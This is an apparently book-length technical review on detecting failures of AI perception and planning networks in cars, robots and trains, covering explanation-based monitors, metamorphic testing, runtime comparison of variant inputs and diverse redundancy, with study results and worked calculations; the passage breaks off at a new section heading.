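Yang and colleagues studied BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, three networks that plan a car's path directly from six cameras. Their attribution method searches for image regions that are sufficient (the planned path hardly changes when the network receives only those regions) and necessary (the path changes a lot without them). They calculated how concentrated the attribution is across the images, how widely it spreads within each image, and how unevenly it is divided among the six cameras. They expected a plan that depended on one small area or one camera to be fragile.

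The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with a collision gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen case without one. A "collision" meant that the planned path overlapped an obstacle in recorded data, not that a car crashed. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor gives 1. A risk score combining the three statistics reached 0.76 to 0.78 on scenes that had not been used to fit it. Scores based only on the number and layout of nearby objects reached 0.55 to 0.60. The 10% of cases with the highest risk scores included 40 to 42% of the cases with the largest path errors.

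Other monitors use the reasons that vision-language-action models write. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) uses a second AI model as a judge to check whether the planned path of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 matches its stated manoeuvre. Judges made many mistakes when given only the path's coordinates. In one case, Alpamayo's stated manoeuvre was to nudge left around a bin, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading because the road curved right. Relative to the lane, the car had moved left. Adding the lane's position reduced the number of matching pairs that the best judge wrongly flagged as mismatches from 15 to 4 out of 74.

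Yu and colleagues also tested how well a mismatch predicts danger. Using 100 plans, nine of which people had judged unsafe, they compared their monitor with SelfOracle and with a simple rule that raises an alarm when another road user is less than about two seconds away.

| Monitor | Unsafe plans flagged (of 9) | False alarms (of 91) | Median time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch, judged by Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 | not measured |
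| Mismatch, judged by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7 | 21 | 3.75 s |
| Mismatch, judged by Qwen3.5-4B | 7 | 32 | 30.5 s |
| Mismatch, judged by Jev 1.14 | 7 | 38 | 0.10 s |
| SelfOracle, simple autoencoder | 3 | 16 | not measured |
| Two-second rule | 4 | 33 | not measured |

The monitor is promising, but nine unsafe plans is a very small sample, and the only judge known to be fast enough to check every plan raised the most false alarms. Before the test, people also removed 50 of the original 150 plans because the reasons given for them were unreliable. Most of these reasons described something that the camera images did not support. A car on the road would have to recognise unreliable reasons itself. NVIDIA has since released a successor to Alpamayo 1.5, and the newer model may behave differently.

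### Why a misleading map can give a good warning

Like an alarm based on the windscreen wipers, an alarm based on attribution maps only has to coincide with failures. It carries information whenever

P(alarm | failure) > P(alarm | no failure)

and a map can satisfy this condition even if it highlights the wrong pixels. Suppose that fog makes the detector unreliable and also makes its attribution maps speckled. An engineer who used the maps to find out what the detector relied on would be misled, but an alarm for speckled maps would still go off in fog, when the train ought to slow down. ThirdEye's results fit this picture, because its most successful score took no account of where the map was bright.

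More faithful maps may still give better warnings. When Yang and colleagues replaced their attribution method with RISE, which did worse in tests of faithfulness, the AUROC for collisions fell for all three networks, from about 0.77 to between 0.64 and 0.73. Three networks and two methods are too few to support a general conclusion, but the result is plausible. A correlation that engineers don't understand is also more likely to stop holding unexpectedly, for example after they retrain the detector or fit a new camera.

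If correlation with failure is all that matters, however, explanations have to be judged against every other signal that correlates with failure. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, made this comparison for monitors that use a driving network's internal activity. One such monitor predicted large path errors with an AUROC of 0.868, while a monitor that used only the car's motion, driving command and planned path reached 0.924. Adding the internal activity to the second monitor did not improve its AUROC, which was then 0.917. They did not test attribution maps, but the same comparison would be a sensible test for any explanation monitor.

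They also found that a high AUROC can be misleading. The driving command alone predicted errors in the car's heading with an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors mostly happen in turns. On strongly curved paths, no monitor predicted errors much better than chance. A train monitor could similarly get a high AUROC by detecting fog, without identifying the foggy images in which the detector had missed a person.

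### Errors that look normal

The detector that relies on safety vests would be hard for an explanation monitor to catch. If nearly everyone in the normal recordings wears a vest, the monitor learns to accept maps that highlight only the vest as normal. When the detector misses a child in a grey coat, there is no detection to explain. The monitor could instead examine a map of the detector's highest "person" score in the image, but that map may look like one from an empty track. This problem did not arise for ThirdEye because DAVE-2 always produces a steering angle to explain.

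Yu and colleagues found similar cases among written reasons. They assembled a further 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes. In five of them, the planned path matched the stated reasons, so even a perfect check for mismatches would have accepted those plans. The judges flagged between seven and ten of the 15.

### Cost, thresholds and simulated failures

ThirdEye's maps are slow to compute because SmoothGrad computes a gradient for each of the 20 noisy copies. Grewal and colleagues found ThirdEye 105 times slower than their ensembles of driving networks, which took between 2.5 and 17.7 milliseconds per image. ThirdEye therefore takes between about a quarter of a second and two seconds per image, while the train's detector has a tenth of a second. They ran everything on an ordinary processor, so a graphics chip would narrow the gap. Yang and colleagues' method is much slower, taking about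 three to 21 minutes per case.

Engineers can save time by checking only some of the images or by using signals that the network has already computed. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) takes the second approach for robots. A small add-on uses the robot model's internal activity to estimate how much of a task is complete, and raises an alarm if progress falls behind the usual schedule. This takes very little computation, but an obstacle detector has no task with a beginning and an end, so it has no progress to measure.

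A threshold that works on one road may not work on another. When Stocco and Calzana set SelfOracle's threshold to allow 5% false alarms, the version with the best autoencoder for DAVE-2 had a false alarm rate of 4.2% in familiar conditions but 13.4% in unfamiliar ones. For ThirdEye, Stocco and colleagues estimated the threshold from three laps in sunshine. A train passes through tunnels, forests and stations on one journey, so it may need a separate threshold for each kind of surroundings. Retraining the detector also changes its maps, so engineers would have to rebuild the record of normal explanations each time.

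Requiring repeated alarms reduces false alarms but catches fewer mismatches. When Yu and colleagues required two mismatches in a row, the share of flags that were correct rose from 58% to 88%, and the share of mismatches caught fell from 88% to 60%.

ThirdEye's 349 simulated failures came from only 71 laps, and several failures in one lap may have had the same cause, so they do not count as 349 independent trials. All of them involved one road-following network, and none involved a person on a track. The experiments also did not connect the alarms to the brakes, so they do not show whether acting on the alarms would have prevented the failures or caused new ones.

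### A trial on working trains

A field trial would have to show that an explanation monitor catches dangerous misses that simpler monitors don't. A railway could add several monitors to the data-coverage trial suggested earlier, in which the detectors do not control the brakes, and run it on different lines and in all seasons. One of the simpler monitors would score camera images, as SelfOracle does. Another would use only the weather, the train's speed, and the detector's recent outputs and confidence. Before the trial, the engineers would use separate recordings to fix each monitor's threshold, so that all had the same expected false-alarm rate.

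A miss would count if the detector failed to report a person near the track while the train still had room to stop, and an alarm would count only if the monitor raised it before that room ran out. Distinguishing a monitor that catches 80% of misses from one that catches 60% takes about 80 independent misses, or somewhat fewer because both monitors judge the same misses. If the detector misses 1% of people, collecting 80 misses would take about 8,000 encounters, many of which could be with people waiting at level crossings or working beside the line. By the 3/n rule, 300 hours without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence that the monitor raises at most one false alarm per 100 hours.

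The engineers should also test whether adding the explanation score to the monitors that need less computation improves their predictions, and report the results for fog and darkness separately. If the score helps, the next step would be to connect the alarm to the brakes on a closed test track, with dummies in place of people. If not, the railway could use the computing time for something else.

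## Does comparing variant inputs in testing reveal dangerous faults?

Explanation monitors have trouble detecting mistakes that look like a detector's ordinary behaviour. Engineers can look for such mistakes more directly before release by altering an image and checking how the detector's output changes, a method software testers call metamorphic testing. It finds many faults with little effort, but some of the differences it finds are harmless, and a detector can pass every comparison while missing the same person in both the original and altered images.

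### Testing without knowing the right answer

A tester normally needs an oracle, a way to decide whether an output is correct. For the train detector, the oracle is a person who marks where people appear in each image. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so annotators can mark only a tiny fraction of them. For some components, there is no single right answer. For example, a car can take the same bend safely at slightly different steering angles.

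Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way around this problem for ordinary software. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network, where checking by hand that no shorter route exists is impractical. If every link works in both directions, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A. If the route passes through C, the distances from A to C and from C to B must add up to the total. The tester can rerun the program on these related inputs and compare the answers without knowing the true shortest distance.

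They were especially interested in tests that a program had passed, which testers usually set aside. In another example, a faulty program searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and finds 25 in the right position. When the tester then searches for the neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40, the program reports that neither is in the list.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey that Chen co-wrote, define a metamorphic relation formally. Let f be the function that the software under test actually computes, X the set of possible inputs and Y the set of possible outputs. A metamorphic relation over n inputs, where n is at least 2, is a set

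R ⊂ Xⁿ × Yⁿ

such that the inputs x₁, …, xₙ and the outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) must together belong to R if the software is correct. The tester chooses one or more source inputs, alters them to make follow-up inputs, runs the software on all of them and checks the relation.

Most relations in use have a simpler form. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations for language tasks, and nearly all of them fit the pattern

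Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

A known relation between two inputs determines how their outputs must be related. If x₂ is a darker copy of x₁, for example, the output must stay the same, with the same people in both. Other changes to the input must change the output predictably, as when an engineer adds a person to the picture and expects one more detection.

### Three tests of the train detector

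Take a camera image 1,920 pixels wide in which the detector has found one person and drawn a box from pixel 1,200 to pixel 1,240. An engineer makes three variants. To compare boxes, the engineer divides the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover, and accepts any score of at least 0.7. (All the figures are invented.)

| Alteration | Expected output | Actual output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
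| Multiply every pixel's brightness by 0.7 | A box in the same place | No box | Violation |
| Mirror the image left to right | A box from pixel 680 to 720 | A box from 684 to 724, score 0.82 | Pass |
| Insert a person on the track 80 metres away | The original box and a new one around the inserted person | The original box only | Violation, if the inserted person looks real |

The engineer has to work out how changing the input should change the output. When an image 1,920 pixels wide is mirrored, a box that ran from 1,200 to 1,240 should run from 1,920 − 1,240 = 680 to 1,920 − 1,200 = 720. A test that required the box to stay in its original position would report a fault in a detector that was working well.

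The tolerance needs just as much care. An error of four pixels hardly matters for the 40-pixel-wide box in the example, but a person far down the line might have a box only ten pixels wide. If that box shifts by two pixels, the score falls to 8/12, or 0.67, and the test reports a violation even though the detector has found the person.

In *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for such cases, developed for neural networks that simulate fluid flow. A tester should use a relation only if it has a sound basis, its preconditions hold, the outputs remain comparable after the alteration, and the tolerance is larger than the measurement error. Besides pass and fail, they allow other verdicts, such as inconclusive or outside the relation's domain.

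Both of the violations in the table need this kind of check. If the original scene was so dark that a person could not see anybody in the darkened variant, the darkening test was outside its domain. For the third test, the engineer should check the size of the inserted person. With a camera whose focal length is 2,000 pixels, somebody 1.7 metres tall at 80 metres should be 2,000 × 1.7 / 80 ≈ 43 pixels tall. A figure twice that height would represent a person 3.4 metres tall, and the detector's failure to find it would not matter much. The inserted person also must not hide the original one, because dropping the first box would then be correct.

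### From rain filters to traffic rules

Researchers began to apply the idea to self-driving cars about ten years ago. *DeepTest* (2017) describes tests of three networks that had done well in a public competition to predict steering angles. The researchers blurred, shifted and brightened road images or added artificial rain and fog, and counted an error when the squared steering error on an altered image was more than λ times the average on the originals. With λ = 5 they reported 6,339 errors and judged 130 of them to be false alarms. When they raised λ from 1 to 10, the number of errors in rain fell from 6,133 to 63. They measured steering error against a human driver's steering angle for the original image, so they still needed recorded answers.

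*DeepRoad* (2018) replaced the simple filters with a neural network that generated more realistic weather. It found thousands of inconsistencies in three steering networks, but could produce only two kinds of weather.

People wrote the relations in both projects. Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *AUTOMT*, instead used language models to extract them from 38 German and 72 Californian traffic rules. Each relation specifies a type of road, a change the tester makes and how the car should respond. For example, the software derived from the red-light rule that a car approaching an intersection should slow down if the tester adds a red light at the roadside. Other AI models then find a suitable recorded scene, edit the image and turn it into a short video. Three experts agreed with about 94% of the relations.

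Making the variants was harder, and automatic checks rejected 59% of those based on German recordings and 52% of those based on Californian ones, mostly because the image editor had not made the requested change. Liang and colleagues ran the method on six driving networks, all much simpler than the software in current self-driving cars. Between 9% and 28% of the tests found violations, depending on the network and region, compared with 5% to 16% of tests using relations written by experts. The automatic method made 46 kinds of change to the scenes and the experts' relations made nine, which probably explains much of the difference.

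### Robots and the choice of tolerance

Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, tested five AI models that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions. The simulated robots had to pick up an object, move it near another, or put it on or in something. The researchers changed the input in five ways and compared the arm's path before and after each change. The path had to stay nearly the same when they replaced a verb with a synonym, added an irrelevant object or changed the lighting. It had to differ when they negated the instruction or moved the target.

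They started from 1,864 runs in which a robot had succeeded and made five variants of each, or 9,320 pairs. For every variant they also checked whether the robot had completed the task. This makes it possible to calculate how well a violation predicts a failed task:

| Tolerance | Pairs with a violation | Task failed, with a violation | Task failed, without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 7,182 | 51% | 30% |
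| 0.2 m | 4,510 | 56% | 37% |
| 0.3 m | 2,300 | 62% | 41% |

Violations predict failure, but not strongly. At the loosest tolerance, robots failed 62% of the tasks with violations and 41% of the others. A loose tolerance also misses most failures. At 0.1 metres, 85% of the failed tasks had violations, but at 0.3 metres only 33% did.

An engineer can learn very little from the number of violations here. Valle and colleagues set the tolerances near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the differences in preliminary runs, which largely determined in advance how many pairs would violate a relation. A railway should derive the tolerance from the hazard, for instance from how far a box can shift before the software places the person outside the train's path.

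A violation in a successful run can still matter. Two experts examined a sample of 192 failures and found that those from violations included collisions, unsteady movements and needlessly long paths. The task check did not detect many of these problems because the object ended up in the right place.

Adding an irrelevant object produced the most violations in most combinations of model and task. An engineer could apply the same test to the train by placing a signal box or a parked van beside the line and checking that the detector still finds the person on the track.

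### Searching for what an update has changed

A developer who retrains a detector needs to know whether the new version has become worse at anything. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, built a search tool for this called CoCoMagic. They tested it in a simulator on two versions of InterFuser, a driving system that combines cameras with a laser scanner. The versions were the original and one retrained on additional data.

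The tool creates a driving scene and an alteration, runs both versions on them, and measures how badly each version violates a relation. It then combines and mutates the scenes and alterations that produced the largest differences, and repeats the process. The researchers used five relations that required the car to slow down, for example when a pedestrian appears or night falls, and six that required its steering to stay the same.

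In one case CoCoMagic found, the car crosses an intersection in clear weather, and the altered scenario adds rain and a pedestrian on the crossing. With these changes, the original version of the driving system stopped at a safe distance, while the retrained version kept its speed and passed close to the pedestrian. With 500 simulations per search, the differences CoCoMagic found were 40% more severe on average than those from random search.

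The researchers also fitted simple rules to the results to describe where the versions differed. One set of rules indicated that the retrained system had become worse when moving slowly with a pedestrian very close on the left, and better when moving slowly in very dark conditions. A single clear regression is valuable evidence for a railway judging whether a retrained detector is at least as good as the old one. A search that finds none is harder to use, because its scenes are chosen deliberately and so give no estimate of how often the new version would do worse in service.

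Searching for severe cases also conflicts with searching for realistic ones. When the researchers started from recorded driving scenes and penalised the tool for departing from them, the results were 47% closer to the recorded scenes, but the tool found 34% fewer distinct cases and the differences were 35% less severe.

### What a violation means

Yousefizadeh and colleagues state that a violation of the relation confirms a safety-relevant problem. This is nearly right logically, because software is wrong if it violates a relation that correct software must satisfy. The weak point is the assumption that correct software must satisfy the relation.

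Liang and colleagues checked the violations they found against human judgement. They showed 118 pairs of original and altered videos to 15 licensed drivers and asked whether the network's speed or steering was reasonable after the change. The table gives the share of all judgements in each category.

| | Drivers judged the response unsafe | Drivers judged it reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Relation violated | 29.3% | 14.8% |
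| Relation satisfied | 19.0% | 36.9% |

The drivers objected to 66% of the responses that violated a relation, about twice the 34% for responses that satisfied one. The test's verdicts matched the drivers' in 66.2% of cases, while random verdicts in the same proportions would have matched in about 50%. The drivers often disagreed with one another, so their opinion is a rough standard. They judged only whether a response was reasonable, and an unreasonable response need not be dangerous.

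Some violations come from badly edited images. The drivers rated the realism of the altered videos at an average of 3.6 on a five-point scale. One driver noticed missing trees, which the image editor had removed to make room for the pedestrians it was adding. If the train detector stops detecting a person after such an edit, an engineer can't tell whether the intended change or the side effect caused the failure.

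The relation itself may be wrong. The software derived from a German rule on speed limits that a car should slow down when a 50 km/h sign appears, but a car already travelling at 40 km/h does not need to. Liang and colleagues therefore apply the relation only to cars above the limit. Another relation required a car to keep its current speed at a green light, so a stationary car would have to stay stopped.

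Some differences are real but harmless. When the tester added snow to one scene, the network kept the same speed, which violated the relation, but the drivers thought the speed was safe. Other differences are noise. Yousefizadeh and colleagues repeated 412 tests that had initially shown a difference between the two versions. In 53 of them (12.9%), the difference fell below the threshold or the case proved invalid, mainly because the simulator did not behave identically each time.

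Results for language models are similar. Cho and colleagues ran about 561,000 variant-input tests on three models, and on average 18% failed. They examined 937 of the failures by hand and found that about 60% were real faults. Testing with labelled answers found more faults overall, but comparing variant inputs exposed some that the labelled tests had missed.

Using many relations makes false alarms more likely. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025), a study of software that locates people's limbs in images, counts an input as failed if it violates any one relation. This is reasonable when engineers are looking for faults, and the study found that different relations exposed different errors. But if each of ten relations independently raised a false alarm on 5% of images, about 40% of images would fail at least one test even if the software had no faults. An engineer comparing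 two detectors would need to report the results for each relation separately.

The method can still be useful before release. If a third of the violations turn out to be harmless, engineers have wasted some time but have found the other two-thirds. The same proportion would be far more troublesome on a moving train that had to act on every violation.

### Consistent and wrong

Comparing variant inputs can miss a dangerous fault when the component makes the same error on every variant. Suppose a detector relies on safety vests to recognise people, and reports a clear track when a child in a grey coat is standing on it. If an engineer darkens or mirrors the image, or adds noise or light rain, the detector still reports a clear track. Every test passes because the tests only check that the outputs match.

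This limitation has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that a set of image pairs all show a person, that the detector misses a share m₁ of the people in the originals and m₂ in the darkened copies, and that in a share v of the pairs it misses the person in exactly one of the two images. Then

|m₁ − m₂| ≤ v ≤ m₁ + m₂

For example, a detector is tested on 1,000 pairs of images, each pair showing one person in an original image and a darkened copy. It misses 100 people in both images and another 30 only in the dark copy. Its miss rate is 10% on the originals and 13% on the dark copies, but the violation rate, the share of pairs where its results differ, is only 3%. If it missed all 1,000 people in both images, the violation rate would fall to zero.

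The inequality implies that if the violation rate is 3%, the two miss rates add up to at least 3%. Testing with valid relations therefore gives a lower limit on the detector's errors. A safety case requires an upper limit, which these comparisons can't provide, however many the detector passes.

Some relations are also poor at finding faults. Li and colleagues planted ten faults in a fluid simulator and checked which relations detected them. Under one relation, renumbering the simulation's grid points should not change the result. The simulator satisfied this relation almost perfectly, but the relation detected none of the faults because none depended on the numbering. A symmetry relation and a check that fluid was conserved each detected some. Engineers could plant faults in copies of the train detector, for instance by training one copy only on people in vests, and drop any relation that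 detects nothing.

Relations that require the output to change expose consistent errors better than relations that require it to stay the same. A detector that always reports a clear track passes the darkening test on every image but fails when the engineer inserts a person. A detector that relies on vests would still pass if every inserted figure wore one, so the engineer should insert children, people lying down and people in grey coats. Because the engineer knows where the inserted person is, this is a labelled test on an artificial image, and its results may not hold for real images.

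Where annotators have marked the people in an image, engineers should check each variant against those marks as well as the other variants. The grey coat would then cause a test failure in every copy. Comparison alone is most useful for the huge number of unmarked images.

### Connecting violations to people on the line

All the driving and robot studies used recordings or simulators, so they do not show how often a violation in testing leads to harm in service. A railway could investigate this link in stages, first checking whether the detector fails in the real conditions that the altered image imitates.

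Suppose artificial darkening makes the detector lose the person in some daylight scenes but not in others. Engineers could choose 200 scenes of each kind, send actors to stand in the same places at dusk, and film them from a train. If the detector missed 20% of the actors in the first group and 10% in the second, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The engineers would have to match the two groups for distance and clothing, because people far away, for example, are hard to see in any light. The detector would lose them more often both after artificial darkening and at dusk, even if the artificial darkness were a poor imitation of dusk.

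The engineers should next find out how long the misses last, and count only those that continue until the train no longer has room to stop. Variants of whole video sequences would be better for this than variants of single images, provided the alteration stays consistent from frame to frame.

To learn whether the violation rate is useful for choosing between detectors, the railway could record it for each of the several dozen detectors in the data coverage trial described earlier. If, among detectors with equal scores on ordinary tests, those with more violations also missed more people when in service, metamorphic testing would add useful information to the ordinary test scores.

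The last stage is to estimate accidents. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (Tagiew, 2023) proposes a measure of obstacle detection for trains that should help to predict the number of accidents for a given perception system in a given operational design domain. That prediction requires knowing how often people are near the track in each condition, how often the detector misses them for too long, and how often the rest of the train fails to compensate. Metamorphic tests could help to identify which conditions to measure, but their raw violation counts could not be used in the calculation. The counts depend on how many darkened images engineers choose to make, and so don't reflect how often a train meets somebody at dusk, which depends on the line's timetable and the season.

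## Can a running system detect trouble by comparing variant inputs?

A train can also compare variant inputs while it is moving. The on-board computer copies the camera image, alters the copy, runs the same AI component on both, and raises an alarm if the relation between the two outputs is too far from the expected one. This needs no labelled images or collection of past failures. In tests on a small rover, one such monitor detected every damaged network but missed many failures caused by outside disturbances.

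### From two steering angles to an alarm

Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, describe a monitor for networks that steer a vehicle from camera images. Its most successful relation on the rover uses a mirror image. A road that bends right in the original bends left in the mirror image, so the steering angle should keep its size and change its sign. If s is the angle for the original and m the angle for the mirror image, the discrepancy is

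u = |−s − m|

If the network steers +6.0 degrees on the original image, it should steer −6.0 degrees on the mirror image. If it steers −5.5 on the mirror image instead, the discrepancy is 0.5 degrees. If it steers +2.0, it is turning the same way in both images, and the discrepancy is 8.0 degrees.

One odd image should not stop a vehicle, so MarMot combines the last ten discrepancies and gives older ones less weight:

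score = u₁ + u₂/2 + u₃/3 + … + u₁₀/10

where u₁ is the most recent. Ten discrepancies of 0.5 give a score of about 1.5. If the latest one jumps to 8.0, the score rises to 9.0, and a second 8.0 takes it to 12.7. A threshold of 12 would therefore ignore a single odd image but respond to two in a row.

Ayerdi and colleagues set the threshold 10% above the highest score in seven normal laps. SelfOracle derives its threshold from an accepted false-alarm rate, but they could not do this because some monitors' scores did not fit a standard distribution. Their method is simple, but the threshold depends entirely on the single highest score from those laps.

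The other four relations require the steering to stay the same when the monitor darkens the image, increases its contrast, adds noise or blurs it. To darken an image, the monitor subtracts 77 from every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. The "contrast" change actually sets the colour saturation of every pixel to 50 on the same scale. The researchers checked by eye that the road was still visible in the altered images and confirmed that the network could drive using them.

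### Tests on a small rover

The rover follows a track marked with coloured tape at up to 0.4 metres per second. The researchers provoked failures by training faulty networks, for instance with wrong labels, applying filters such as artificial fog to the camera images, and changing the surroundings by covering the tape, placing obstacles or shining a torch. Every run ended with both front wheels outside the track. The table gives, for the first circuit and then the second, the share of runs in which each monitor raised an alarm.

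| Cause of failure | Runs per circuit | Mirror relation | Other four relations | SelfOracle, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged network | 30 | 100%, 100% | 77 to 83% | 12%, 9% |
| Image filter | 52 | 35%, 65% | 4 to 33% | 17%, 27% |
| Changed surroundings | 9 | 44%, 56% | 0 to 33% | 18%, 11% |

The mirror relation caught all 60 runs with damaged networks. The researchers used only three types of damage, each at two strengths, so these are not 60 independent trials. The mirror relation still did much better than SelfOracle, which examines only the camera images.

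In normal driving, the mirror relation raised no false alarms in 30 laps of the first circuit and three in 35 laps of the second. Ayerdi and colleagues report the second rate as 10%, though three in 35 is nearer 9%. A lap of the second circuit took about 24 seconds, so that is at least 13 false alarms an hour. All seven laps used to set the threshold came from the first circuit, which may explain why the false alarms occurred on the second.

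The researchers also recorded runs with milder damage or disturbances, in which the rover stayed on the track. With mildly damaged networks, the mirror relation raised an alarm in 53% of these harmless runs on the first circuit and 23% on the second. A higher threshold would have prevented these false alarms without missing any failures, because every run that ended in failure scored higher than every harmless one. Changing the threshold would not have fixed the results for image filters on the first circuit, where the relation raised an alarm in 50% of harmless runs but only 35% of those that ended in failure.

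### Seven seconds or forty

Ayerdi and colleagues suggest that the monitor caught fewer external disturbances because it had less time to detect them. After a disturbance began, the rover left the track in about seven seconds on the first circuit and five on the second. With a damaged network, it stayed on the track for about 40 seconds on the first circuit and 20 on the second.

A rough calculation supports them. Suppose the monitor has the same chance of raising an alarm in every second of trouble. If it catches 35% of failures in seven seconds, it would catch 91% in 40 seconds. If it catches 65% in five seconds, it would catch 98% in 20. Time alone could therefore account for most of the gap in detection rates between disturbances and damaged networks. It cannot explain why the monitor did better on the second circuit, where it had less time. The researchers speculate that broken lines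 and an extra line on that circuit made the rover drive more erratically, which made trouble easier to notice.

A further analysis counted only alarms that came some time before the rover left the track. For external disturbances, the results of all the monitors became much worse when one or two seconds' warning was required. For damaged networks, MarMot's results hardly changed even when the requirement was four seconds.

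An alarm two seconds before trouble would be almost useless for a train that needs about 28 seconds to stop, but one that reveals a damaged network early in the journey would be valuable. The rover tests replayed recordings and did not connect the alarms to the controls, so they did not show whether stopping or slowing down would have prevented the failures.

### Different winners in the simulator

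The researchers repeated the test with the simulated DAVE-2 recordings made for ThirdEye, leaving out failures that followed too soon after the previous one. This left 65 failures in bad weather or darkness and 180 with damaged networks.

| Monitor | False alarms in normal driving | Weather and darkness: failures caught | Damaged networks: failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker image | 10% | 34% | 64% |
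| Higher contrast | 20% | 17% | 88% |
| Added noise | 0% | 34% | 64% |
| Blur | 10% | 0% | 51% |
| Mirror image | 20% | 54% | 43% |
| SelfOracle, best version | 17% | 100% | 79% |

MarMot's headline results for the simulator, 54% and 88%, come from two different relations. The mirror relation caught every damaged network on the rover but fewer than half of the simulator failures. SelfOracle, an image-based monitor, caught every failure in bad weather or darkness, so this type of monitor again did better in unfamiliar conditions.

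The false-alarm rates are imprecise, since a single false alarm raises the rate by ten percentage points. They may also be too low, because the normal recording was part of the network's training data.

Ayerdi and colleagues recommend choosing relations for each vehicle after a preliminary trial, such as the mirror relation alone for the rover, or the contrast and noise relations together for the simulated car. This is sensible, but the chosen relations would need testing on new recordings, because the best of five relations in one trial may have come first partly by luck.

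### The cost of a second run

Checking each relation requires a simple image change and one more run of the network. On the rover's small processor, which had no graphics chip, four of the five relations took less than a tenth of a second per image, fast enough for a camera that takes ten images a second. The noise relation took 0.169 seconds, probably because of an inefficient implementation. The fastest version of SelfOracle took 0.011 seconds.

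A railway would use a larger network. If one run of its detector takes 40 milliseconds, processing the original and one variant takes 80, which fits within the 100 milliseconds available. Two more variants would bring the total to 160 milliseconds, so the railway would have to check fewer images or install more computing hardware.

*ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a newer method that alters only the objects the detector has found and measures uncertainty by the variance of the resulting detection scores. Scores of 0.92, 0.90 and 0.91 for a person would suggest a reliable detection, while 0.85, 0.40 and 0.65 would suggest a doubtful one. The method would not check a person for whom the detector produced no candidate box.

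Other recent monitors don't compare variant inputs. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) describes a monitor trained to predict collisions from the way signals pass between the modules of Baidu's Apollo driving software. In a simulator, it took 2.49 milliseconds and gave a median warning of 2.8 to 4.2 seconds. A railway would need to establish what running its detector a second time adds to a monitor this fast.

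### Running one detector on several copies

When a detector's outputs disagree, it matters which image produced the detection. If the detector finds a person in the original image but not in the darkened copy, the train will brake anyway. If it finds a person only in the copy, the obvious response is to act on that detection. The computer then combines several outputs as well as monitoring one of them.

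Engineers at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center have developed the comparison of variant inputs into a form of redundancy. Safety-critical computers often perform a calculation two or three times and compare the results bit by bit, treating any mismatch as a hardware error. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities*, presented in 2024, proposes giving each run a slightly different image and comparing what the outputs mean. Two boxes around the same person then count as agreement even if their edges differ by a pixel. In *Safexplain*, Caro Roca, Brando Guillaumes and colleagues say the aim is to make it less likely that a single hardware fault or wrong prediction will cause a failure.

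*GPU Implementation of Semantic Diverse DMR and TMR for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024) presents the accompanying tool, which runs a standard object detector two or three times and offers 17 image changes, including mirroring, shifting and adding noise. The tool maps the detected boxes back to their positions in the original image and merges the results by voting, averaging or taking the maximum. Running three copies at full speed requires three parallel computing units.

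The choice of merging rule affects safety. Suppose the detector reports a person when its score exceeds 0.5, and its scores on three copies are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.35. A majority vote and the average (0.42) both give no person, but the maximum gives a person. If the detector independently missed 10% of people on each copy, voting would miss 2.8% and the maximum 0.1%. If it also independently reported a non-existent person on each copy in 1% of images, the maximum would do so in 3% of images and voting in 0.03%. Using the maximum would therefore make the train safer, but false alarms would delay it more often.

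Di Giandomenico, Masetti and colleagues (2025), in *Using Metamorphic Relations in Redundancy-based Fault/Intrusion Tolerance*, give a rule for identifying the wrong output among three. The system compares the output for the original input with the output for each variant:

| Agrees with variant 1 | Agrees with variant 2 | Output judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | None |
| No | Yes | Variant 1 |
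| Yes | No | Variant 2 |
| No | No | Original |

In the last case, the system works out the right answer for the original from one of the variants. The rule is valid if at most one of the three outputs is wrong, so Di Giandomenico and colleagues run a different program on each input, because identical programs are likely to fail together. With a single network, the last case could be dangerous because the rule would discard a correct detection of a person in the original image if the network missed that person in both variants. The railway-sign checker described earlier caused a similar problem when it rejected genuine stop signs.

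### Why hardware faults are easier to catch

A chip with a permanent defect may make the same mistake both times it processes the same image, so comparing the outputs won't reveal the defect. If the images differ, the defect corrupts the two calculations differently, and the comparison exposes it.

*Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems*, by Jha, Cui and colleagues, uses consecutive camera frames as the variants, so the system doesn't have to create any. It sends alternate frames to two copies of the same driving software. Consecutive frames differ greatly in their individual bits but show nearly the same scene, so healthy copies should issue similar commands. Each copy processes half the frames, and the system needs twice the memory but no extra processor. In simulated driving, it detected about 87% of the dangerous faults injected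 into the graphics chip, and about 87% of its alarms were correct. It raised no alarms when there was no fault.

Jha and colleagues exclude errors in what the network has learned, which both copies would share.

### Errors that cancel

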